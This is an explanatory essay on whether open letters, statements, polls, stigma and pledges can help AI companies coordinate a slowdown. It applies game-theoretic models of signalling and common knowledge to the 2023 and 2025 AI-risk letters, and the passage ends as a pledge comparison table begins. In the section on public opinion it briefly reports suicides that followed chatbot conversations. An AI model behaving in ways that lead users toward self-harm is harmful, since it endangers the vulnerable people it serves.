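Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator really is agile, but a harmless frog can have the bright colours of a poisonous one. A cost can make an easily faked signal reliable, provided that honest senders can bear it. In a mathematical model by Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor (2018), players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could apologise after failing to cooperate. Cooperation could evolve if apologies were costly or hard to fake, but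 only if the same players met often enough and some were initially willing to risk accepting an apology.

Signals can also become less reliable over time. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Rosenstock's example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. If regulators and customers reward AI companies for a particular safety score, companies will learn to raise the score, whether or not their systems become safer. A sacrifice that was convincing the first time may be less convincing once rivals know how much goodwill it earned.

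Rosenstock doubts that observers should focus on extracting promises and making them credible, because everyone would like the benefits of a promise without the burden of keeping it, and outsiders find it hard to check compliance in a field as technical as AI. Rosenstock suggests paying more attention to what companies reveal through their ordinary work or by letting auditors in. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how well any such signal has worked. Rosenstock also notes, among other difficulties, that signals costly enough to be informative might be too costly for a company that has to compete.

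### Credibility without common knowledge, and the reverse

A signal can be credible without creating common knowledge. Suppose company B learns from a former employee of company A that A secretly held back a profitable model for eight weeks. B now has good reason to think A is sincere, but the other companies have learned nothing. A doesn't know that B has found out, so it has no new reason to expect B to slow down. B can work this out, and has to allow for the possibility that A will race because it doubts B will slow down.

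Conversely, a statement can be common knowledge without making its signatories' sincerity common knowledge. Suppose the heads of five companies sign a warning that appears on every front page. Each knows that the others have seen it, and that the others know this too. But if nine in ten sincere companies and eight in ten insincere ones would have signed, an observer who was 50 percent sure that a given company was sincere is now only 53 percent sure.

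Publicity and cost can reinforce each other. A commitment that ties a company's hands requires an audience, and breaking it does the company more damage as more people hear of it. A company can sink costs in secret, but this reassures nobody. A company's best chance of starting a joint slowdown is an act that its rivals see together and that would have been too costly for an insincere company.

Four questions help to judge how close a letter, pledge, resignation or delay comes to this:

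1. **Who saw the signal, and saw others see it?** Companies that hear of it separately may not know that the others have heard.
2. **What exactly did it assert?** The sender may have declared that AI is dangerous, that it favours a slowdown, or that it will itself slow down under stated conditions. Only the last tells rivals what to expect of it.
3. **Would an insincere sender have sent it too?** The answer depends on what the signal cost this sender, what it would have cost an insincere one, and what each stood to gain.
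4. **What followed?** Later conduct can show whether the sender kept its word and whether others responded, though they may have acted for other reasons.

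## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that people should expect to lose control once machines outsmarted them. In 2017 many AI researchers endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, according to which advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth". So before 2023 a researcher could say in public that AI might one day be dangerous, but it was harder to say that AI might kill everyone and that it was time to act.

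In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), the machine learning researcher David Krueger writes that he had assumed his colleagues had good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years in the field, he thought the main reasons were cultural and historical, since AI had already been through several waves of hype that came to nothing. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, said there was a lot of "pent up anxiety" about AI, which he thought people kept to themselves for fear of being called "Luddite scaremongers" (Albergotti, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, 2023).

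### Why people hide what they think

The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's private views in public because of social pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used it to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was about to replace him, told close associates that the Shah would survive. Many Iranians who disliked the regime had hidden their dislike, so neither the CIA nor the revolutionaries could tell how many there were.

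In Kuran's model, a person choosing what to say in public weighs her reputation against her integrity. She ignores the effect on politics, because one person among millions changes almost nothing. Joining the opposition hurts her reputation less when the opposition looks larger, and hiding her view damages her integrity more the more strongly she holds it.

Suppose that a researcher who speaks up about AI faces a penalty of 10 if no colleague has done so, and that this penalty falls steadily to zero as the share of colleagues speaking rises to 100 percent. If staying silent carries a penalty of 3 in lost self-respect, she speaks once 70 percent of her colleagues have, and that share is her threshold. A more worried colleague, whose penalty for silence is 8, has a threshold of 20 percent.

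Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) showed how much can depend on the exact spread of such thresholds. His example was a riot, but it works equally well for speaking out. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, one will speak even if nobody else does, one will speak after hearing one other person, one after hearing two, and so on up to 99. The first person prompts the second, those two prompt the third, and so on until all 100 have spoken. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, only the first person speaks.

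In Granovetter's general rule, *F*(*r*) is the share of people whose threshold is *r* or less. If a share *r* has spoken by one moment, *F*(*r*) will have spoken by the next, and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the altered crowd, it stops at 1 percent. An observer would conclude that the first crowd was full of radicals and the second contained a single crank, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

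Real crowds may be less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes such cascades less sensitive to small changes in the group. If someone with a threshold of 2 occasionally speaks after only one other person has, a stalled cascade can restart.

An open letter is another way past the gap. Its organisers can collect signatures privately and publish them all at once, so nobody has to speak alone. The two best-known attempts to do this for AI came within ten weeks of each other.

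Some AI researchers were worried before the letters, but it is less clear that they were hiding their fears. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, reported a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent probability to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Giving that estimate does not mean a researcher secretly wanted to campaign about the risk. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, described a later survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers whose answers suggested that most were not concerned about an existential threat.

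Some researchers may also have changed their minds rather than lost their fear of speaking. *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher's memoir of arguing about AI risk, credits large language models with showing the field that the problems were real. The evidence for preference falsification among AI researchers is mostly testimony like Tegmark's, from people who wanted others to speak up.

### The March letter

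The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, appeared about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

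Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Other AI research could continue. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. OpenAI had written that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and the letter responded, "That point is now."

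By the Future of Life Institute's count, 31,810 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk. Because the letter leaked early, some people added names that were not their own. The institute tightened its checks, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), but for the first few days readers could not be sure that everyone on the list had signed.

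The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter. OpenAI's Sam Altman complained that it lacked technical detail about where to pause. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time". Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, wrote in TIME that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. The technology news site The Decoder noted that three DeepMind researchers had signed, but they could not commit their employer.

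The technology executives who did sign had less work to pause. Emad Mostaque's company, Stability AI, was best known for generating images. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. He had warned about AI for years, but a pause in frontier development would also have given a new company time to catch up, so observers could not tell from his signature which motive he had.

The signatures did not show that the signatories wanted a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. These signatories signed because they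 thought AI was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to notice.

This is a small sample of people willing to talk, but Tegmark also told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

One motive that Struckman and Kupiec heard resembles the coordination problem between companies. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, thought a pause unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to join it. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure to compete, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

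If so, the companies were in a stag hunt and lacked a reason to expect restraint from each other. The letter could not supply one, because outsiders wrote it. No leading company responded with a pledge to pause if named rivals did the same. Altman's remark about GPT-5 described OpenAI's existing plans and did not commit the company to anything.

No leading company paused. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up and were investing vast sums in infrastructure for larger models. Reiner suspected that they had moved more slowly than they would have without the letter, but admitted that nobody could know.

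### The May statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence. Krueger had suggested the format because a short statement could win broader agreement than a letter. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

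This time the heads of the three leading companies signed: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did senior executives at Microsoft, two co-founders of xAI, and professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) identifies Meta's leaders as a major absence. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, openly dismissed fears of extinction from AI. The center checked each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the forged signatures that had appeared on the March letter.

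The organisers described their purpose using a term from game theory. Their short preface says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant "to create common knowledge of the growing number of experts" who share that concern. A researcher who had thought she was alone in her concern could now see Hinton's name, and could also expect that her head of department, her students and any journalist who called her had seen it.

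The 22-word extinction statement still left room for misunderstanding. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed it, later wrote on his blog that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not the word "extinction".

### Two kinds of signature

The same four questions bring out how differently the two texts worked.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
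|---|---|---|
| Who saw it, and saw others see it? | A worldwide audience, at first unsure which names were genuine | A worldwide audience, with names checked beforehand |
| What did it assert? | Laboratories should stop training larger models for at least six months | The risk of extinction deserves priority |
| Would an insincere company head have signed? | Probably not, if the company was at the frontier | Probably |
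| What did the leading companies do? | They refused and carried on | Three of their heads signed and carried on |

Observers could learn little about the companies from either text. If 20 percent of sincere company heads and 5 percent of insincere ones would have signed the March letter, a signature would have raised an observer's confidence that a head was sincere from 50 to 80 percent. But no head of a leading company signed, and a refusal would have lowered that confidence only to about 46 percent, because most sincere heads would have refused too. They may have thought six months too short, verification impossible or the timing wrong. The May statement was uninformative for the opposite reason, because a company head could sign it, sincerely or not, and go back to training the next model.

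Academics' signatures are better evidence. A professor with no AI product to sell and a reputation to lose has little reason to feign a fear of extinction, so her signature can be informative even though it is cheap talk. Publishing hundreds of names at once lowered the reputational risk of signing, which made each signature a weaker sign of how strongly that person felt. But this tradeoff suited the center's purpose, which was to show how many experts took the risk seriously.

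After May 2023 it was close to common knowledge that many leading scientists and three rival chief executives were willing to say that AI might cause human extinction. None of the three could easily claim later that he had not thought of this risk. The statement left open how likely extinction was, how soon it might come, and what anyone should do about it. A chief executive could conclude that his own company should build the technology first because it was more careful than its rivals. The March letter had called for a pause, but it showed only that thousands of people outside the leading companies were willing to sign it. In October 2025 the institute tried to combine a demand with wide support in a statement against building superintelligence.

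### Marketing, capture and distraction

Critics suggested that the chief executives had commercial reasons to sign. A warning that a product could end humanity also advertises how powerful the product is. It might also invite regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them, for example by supporting licences that small competitors cannot afford. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru objected that some of the people warning about AI had put billions of dollars into it.

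The charge is hard to dismiss for company heads, because both sincere and cynical ones could have signed. It explains the other signatures poorly, since professors of climate science and nuclear technology had nothing to sell, and Hinton and Bengio did not need the publicity. Meta's leaders also had AI models to promote but did not sign, though they may have expected regulation to suit Meta less well than its rivals. Aguirre accused the large technology companies of lobbying aggressively against regulation in the year after the letter. Such lobbying is hard to reconcile with wanting to be regulated, although a company can support one rule and oppose another.

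LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called the March letter virtue signalling. Others thought it added to the hype. The Future of Life Institute replied that human-level AI was the declared goal of many laboratories and that no known law of nature ruled it out. The institute conceded that it might be wrong, but thought the consequences would be too large to ignore if it was right.

Gebru and others also argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. The institute replied that it worked on those harms too, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that societies can manage more than one risk at a time. Neither reply settles whether audiences' attention is limited.

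### Effects on public opinion

The best evidence on that question is discouraging for the organisers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked at internet searches after the letter, the statement and the British government's AI summit of November 2023. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

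Polls moved little as well. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, about 60 percent of people say in various surveys that they worry about losing control of AI, and this share has held steady. The Center for AI Safety had cited a poll, taken before its statement, in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. The questions differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the public was already worried. People did not treat the worry as urgent, though, and in a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

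In October 2025 the researchers also tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 placed them fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children instead.

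This method ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked theme may still persuade people. The test also did not use the two 2023 texts or their signatories, and the signatories' authority was most of the texts' appeal. The search data are more direct evidence, but they cannot show what would have happened without the texts.

The letter and the statement may have mainly affected officials and experts, rather than the general public, by changing what they could say to each other without embarrassment. Tegmark told Albergotti that politicians suddenly felt comfortable asking questions about AI, and the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) cited congressional hearings and emergency meetings at the White House. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the May statement and wrote that his government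 was looking at it "very carefully". These reactions fit this explanation, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared in the few months before the letter, and either might have led to the hearings without it.

### Whether 2023 was too early

Amodei signed the May statement but not the March letter. In 2026, when he himself called for a slower pace, he said that a pause had made little sense in 2023. That could be right, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a pause below the safety threshold gives up profit without preventing any harm, and the successors to GPT-4 did not cause a catastrophe.

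The letter's defenders would reply that nobody knew at the time where the threshold was. Tegmark compared the companies to drivers speeding towards a cliff in thick fog. Aguirre objected that even the more careful companies meant to keep experimenting until their experiments were "manifestly dangerous", and only then to consider stopping. By that point, he argued, the front wheels may already be over the edge. The letter's defenders also wanted to use the six months to work on safety protocols, audits and regulation that would be needed later, and they expected that work to take longer than the pause.

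They could add that an early pause would have built trust, like the smaller first step in Kydd's model of reassurance. But the pause proposed in 2023 might have required so little that an insincere company would have joined too. The letter allowed companies to train models up to the level of GPT-4, which most had yet to reach, and OpenAI was not training a successor.

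## The 2025 superintelligence statement and beliefs about what others believe

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Like the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement, the institute said it wanted to create common knowledge, in this case of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

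More than 700 people signed the statement before the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Hinton, Bengio and Russell were among them, but many of the others came from outside science. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, five Nobel laureates, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

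The Center for AI Safety soon counted over 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. In July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015 for the same statement, so the total is uncertain.

The political mix of signatories may matter more than their number. A Republican legislator who worries that caution about AI looks left-wing can point to Bannon, and a Democrat can point to Rice. Both can expect colleagues to have seen those names, because the launch was international news.

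### A demand that companies could refuse

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), Altman, Hassabis, Dario Amodei and three of Amodei's co-founders at Anthropic signed the extinction statement in 2023. None of them signed the superintelligence statement in 2025. The institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) records signatures from six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but none from the leaders of those companies. Nobody at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed. The only chief executive on the institute's list was Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer Z.ai.

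The difference between the two texts explains much of this. The 2023 statement did not require companies to do anything, whereas the 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which OpenAI and Meta have said they intend to build. If either company's head had signed it, he would have been calling for a ban on his own plans, and employees and journalists would have reminded him of that whenever the company released a new model. His signature would therefore have been much better evidence of sincerity than a signature on the 2023 statement.

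His refusal is less informative, because a chief executive who would welcome a joint slowdown could still have objected to the text. The statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition, who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support is enough. The definition of superintelligence also varies. The website describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release requires only that it outperform all humans at *most* of them, so a company might build AI that meets the second definition well before it builds AI that meets the first.

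The signatories also read the demand differently. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, called superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary", which sounds like opposition to building them at all. Readers of the list know that all the signatories want development to stop for now, but they don't know that the signatories agree on when it could resume.

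Zhang's signature is hard to interpret, because a developer that trails the leaders could benefit from a prohibition that stops them, as xAI could have from a pause in 2023. But the signature is also evidence against the common claim that no Chinese company would ever support restraint, since at least one chief executive has done so publicly.

The online essay *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei should have signed, because all three have said that they would slow down if they could or that they wish there were more time. It calls their insistence that coordination is impossible "an awfully convenient belief" for people in their position. A reader replied that the statement lacks an explicit condition. In the stag hunt, a company can consistently favour a ban that binds everyone and keep racing until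 there is one. Because the statement does not say this, a chief executive who signed and kept building would look like a hypocrite, which could deter sincere leaders as well as insincere ones.

None of the leading companies stopped working towards superintelligence after the statement. In July 2026 Amodei did sign a softer letter, which Fortune (2026) described as asking for government help to build tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

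### The poll released with the statement

The institute launched the statement with a poll, to show support from the public as well as from prominent people. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop "superhuman AI" until it was shown to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, with 30 percent choosing "never". Another 16 percent were content for companies to develop it as quickly as possible or through normal business processes.

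The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, while 12 percent opposed strong regulation. Tegmark summarised the poll by saying that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone except the 5 percent who chose "as quickly as possible", so the 95 percent includes people who were undecided and about one in ten respondents who would let companies proceed as they do with any other product.

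Some respondents also seem to have agreed with whatever they were asked about. Among those who worked in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, even though heavy regulation was that group's most popular option. The exact percentages may therefore be unreliable, but other pollsters have found the same general attitude. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that majorities in both parties supported mandatory safety standards and that 86 percent of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

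Although 64 percent of respondents were against developing superhuman AI under current conditions, 67 percent expected it to be developed and only 23 percent thought that anything would prevent it. This bears more directly on coordination, because people who think a technology is inevitable have little reason to campaign against it. But the question was about what will happen, and someone could expect companies to build superintelligence while knowing that most of the country disapproves. To find out whether people know that, a pollster has to ask them what they think others believe.

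### Guessing what others think

A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. Pluralistic ignorance is psychologists' term for most members of a group misjudging what the group thinks. Preference falsification can cause it, because people who hide their views mislead those around them. Other possible causes are a loud minority and the habit of assuming that most people think like one's friends.

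Researchers have hardly measured second-order beliefs about AI risk. The polls above asked only for people's own opinions, and no published survey appears to have asked the public or lawmakers for both their own opinions and their estimates of other people's. The best evidence comes from a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked them whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues would agree. The 327 respondents who met the survey's criteria were about 5 percent of the field's active authors.

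There was little sign of a hidden majority on AI risk. Fifty-eight percent agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence and its risks should be a significant priority for the field, and the researchers' guesses were split in much the same way, so they knew the subject was controversial. Thirty-six percent thought that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed told the organisers they would have accepted a milder wording.

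The same researchers badly misjudged their colleagues' views on other questions. In the survey's largest error, they guessed on average that 47 percent of their colleagues thought scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, when only 17 percent did. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses did slightly worse than those only slightly confident. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models had given a false impression of what the field believed.

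The survey paper also notes that researchers already knew general AI was controversial, but that publishing the results could let them know their colleagues knew it too. The survey took place in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released, so its figures may no longer hold.

Experts on a related subject also estimated one another's views fairly accurately. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), four groups of experts forecast how widely the public would accept that some computers have minds, and guessed their peers' forecasts. The average guesses were 3.6 to 8.4 points too low, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

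Experts may know their colleagues better than they know the public. In a Pew Research Center survey described in EMARKETER's *Experts miscalculate consumers' AI trust and use*, 79 percent of AI specialists thought that consumers use AI several times a day, while 27 percent of consumers said they did. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) found in a survey that senior staff in the US Congress systematically misjudged their constituents' opinions. That study did not cover AI, but it gives some reason to doubt that legislators know how their voters feel about it.

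The data on climate change are much better. Sparkman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. Support for major climate policies ranged from 66 to 80 percent, but respondents on average guessed that it was only 37 to 43 percent.

Peter Andre and colleagues found a similar gap worldwide in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024). They asked almost 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many of their compatriots they thought would.

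| Question | Who answered | Agreed or supported | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can scaling up existing methods solve almost any NLP problem? (Michael and colleagues) | NLP researchers | 17% | 47% |
| Is most published NLP research of dubious value? (Michael and colleagues) | NLP researchers | 67% | 48% |
| Could a language model trained only on text understand language? (Michael and colleagues) | NLP researchers | 51% | 49% |
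| Do you support major climate policies? (Sparkman and colleagues) | American adults | 66–80% | 37–43% |
| Would you give 1% of your income to fight global warming? (Andre and colleagues) | Adults in 125 countries | 69% | 43% |

Such errors can be corrected, at least for a while. In *Misperceived social norms and willingness to act against climate change* (2024), Andre and colleagues told some Americans how many of their fellow citizens tried to fight global warming or thought that people should. These participants then gave more to a climate charity and supported climate policies more strongly than those who had not been told. The effect was strongest among people who doubted that global warming was real or dangerous.

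AI opinion may not have the same gap. Climate change has been a partisan issue in America for decades, which gives people a reason to overestimate the opposition. Correcting beliefs about AI opinion could also lower, as well as raise, people's estimates of how worried others are. In a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), only 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry, and 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. A reader who knows the field mainly through the signatures of 2023 would probably have guessed a much higher first figure and a lower second one.

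A researcher can take extinction seriously and still worry more about misuse. More than three in four of the experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. So the share of AI researchers who appear to fear a catastrophe depends heavily on which question they are asked, and any campaign to tell people what experts think has to choose which figure to publicise.

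Andre and colleagues also told people one at a time, which does not create common knowledge. A poll on the front page of every newspaper would come closer if people trusted the pollster, but many would not trust one working for a campaign group.

### Stating the danger without apology

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that people who work on AI policy make this kind of error about the officials they meet. He published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* in 2025, a few months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. In it, he argues that people should say what they believe about the danger, loudly and often, without treating the belief as shameful.

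Soares reasons that listeners take social cues from how a speaker talks about the risk of extinction. An embarrassed laugh tells them that the belief is embarrassing, and they are more likely to treat the risk as a serious problem if she plainly describes it as one. He adds that she need not sound like an outsider, since Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers have all said that the danger is real, and that she can ask a dismissive listener what he knows that they don't.

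Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that this worry was much too small, and that superintelligence might wipe out humanity in a process that could begin within three years. If the story is typical, advocates have been softening their message for an audience that was already more alarmed than they were willing to sound.

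This example may well not be typical. An official who accepts a dinner invitation from people worried about AI is probably more worried than most. Some critics also suggested to Soares that politicians just say what their supporters want to hear. His other evidence, prominent readers' warm response to an advance copy of the book, has a similar weakness, because he and Yudkowsky also wrote to many famous people who never answered.

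Many people in policy believe that blunt speech has drawbacks. Officials may stop inviting an adviser known for predicting extinction, and she then loses the chance to argue for audits or reporting rules that would have reduced the risk somewhat. She may also lose credibility if several years pass without a disaster, even if she never gave a date. Soares would reply that vague warnings have drawbacks too. If advocates ask for strict rules while mentioning only modest dangers, officials will reasonably think the rules are out of proportion.

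Another objection, from Trippenbach and colleagues, is that most ordinary voters may dismiss the message "if anyone builds it, everyone dies." They add that people already active in AI safety are poor judges of how voters will respond, because such warnings moved them to act.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard in 2026 reacted quite differently to a talk and discussion about extinction from AI. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe if developers faced no restrictions rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards. Those who had known least about the subject moved the most. But these people had chosen to attend, and their initial median of 50 percent shows how unusual they were. They also heard an extended argument, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues tested short messages.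 Both results could be right if blunt warnings persuade people who will listen for an hour but not those who glance at a slogan.

Neither study tested Soares's main claim, which is about the speaker's manner. Testing it would require two groups to hear the same warning, one from a confident speaker and the other from an apologetic one. People can also follow his advice without making claims as strong as his. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent follows it by saying "5 percent" without embarrassment, and she would mislead people if she repeated the title of his book as her own view.

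### Could stigma do the work of enforcement?

Some people who fear AI hope that speaking plainly about the danger could eventually make enforcement unnecessary. Most drivers stop at a red light even when no police are watching, because everyone knows what it means and expects others to stop. Similarly, if everyone knew that building an uncontrollable AI was reckless, and knew that everyone else thought so, perhaps hardly anyone would try. Developers who did would lose friends, recruits and investors. On this view, polls already show that most people think it is reckless, and they only have to learn that most others agree.

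The game between the two companies shows how this might work. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a company gets 5 by racing while its rival slows and 4 if both slow. Suppose that public disgust costs a company 1.5 whenever it races. Racing against a rival that slows now earns 3.5, which is less than 4. Racing against a rival that races earns 0.5, still better than the 0 for slowing alone. This turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each company will slow if it is at least 50 percent sure that the other will. A penalty below 1 would leave racing the best choice whatever the rival did, and one above 2 would make slowing the best choice.

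A third company might care less about its reputation, or expect so large a prize that it would race despite the penalty. That company may build the dangerous system itself. If slowing is worth nothing to the other two unless everyone does it, they also lose their reason to hold back. Each would then get 0 by slowing and 0.5 by racing, so they race too, despite the stigma.

The chance of such an exception grows with the number of developers and with time. If stigma has a 95 percent chance of restraining each of five companies in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold back that year is 77 percent. The chance that they all hold back for ten years is about 8 percent. Real companies watch each other and share the same critics, so their decisions are not independent, and a strong norm could last longer. But the number of organisations able to build a given system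 tends to rise as computing becomes cheaper.

Scientists widely agreed that nobody should yet create babies with edited genes, and almost all of them complied. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway. His colleagues condemned him and a court sent him to prison. The norm could survive his violation because the harm was limited to a few children, whereas a norm against building an AI system that might kill everyone has to prevent even the first violation.

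Stigma also depends on whose opinion the developers care about. In the Bryson Gillette poll, people who worked in AI were the group most likely to support unrestricted development. Only 15 current employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed the superintelligence statement by November 2025. An engineer whose friends and colleagues admire the work may not care much about public opinion. Some developers believe that their own company is the safest one to build superintelligence, and they could accept public anger as a consequence of doing the right thing. A military laboratory could avoid public anger by working in secret.

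Supporters of stigma can reply that it does not have to persuade the chief executive. A frontier model takes very large numbers of chips, a lot of money and many skilled people, so a company can fail if others refuse to provide them. This is a better argument than the comparison with traffic lights, since a driver who runs a red light needs nobody's help and also risks being hit. But stigma would still have to make nearly all the important suppliers refuse, and a rich company can pay more to those who hesitate.

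Most countries use fines as well as social disapproval to deter bad driving. The signatories of the October 2025 statement likewise asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A prohibition could restrain a company undeterred by disapproval, provided governments could detect what it was building and were willing to stop it.

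## Company safety pledges, from 2023 to the White House Accord of 2026

Unlike the open letters of 2023 and 2025, which set out what other people wanted companies to do, a safety pledge states what a company itself will do. A rival deciding whether to slow down needs this information most. By making a written pledge, a company tries to bind itself, but this works only if outsiders can see a breach and punish it.

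Governments have obtained three main sets of pledges from AI companies. Joe Biden's White House collected the first in July 2023. The British and South Korean governments announced the second at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the third, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
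|---|---|---|---|
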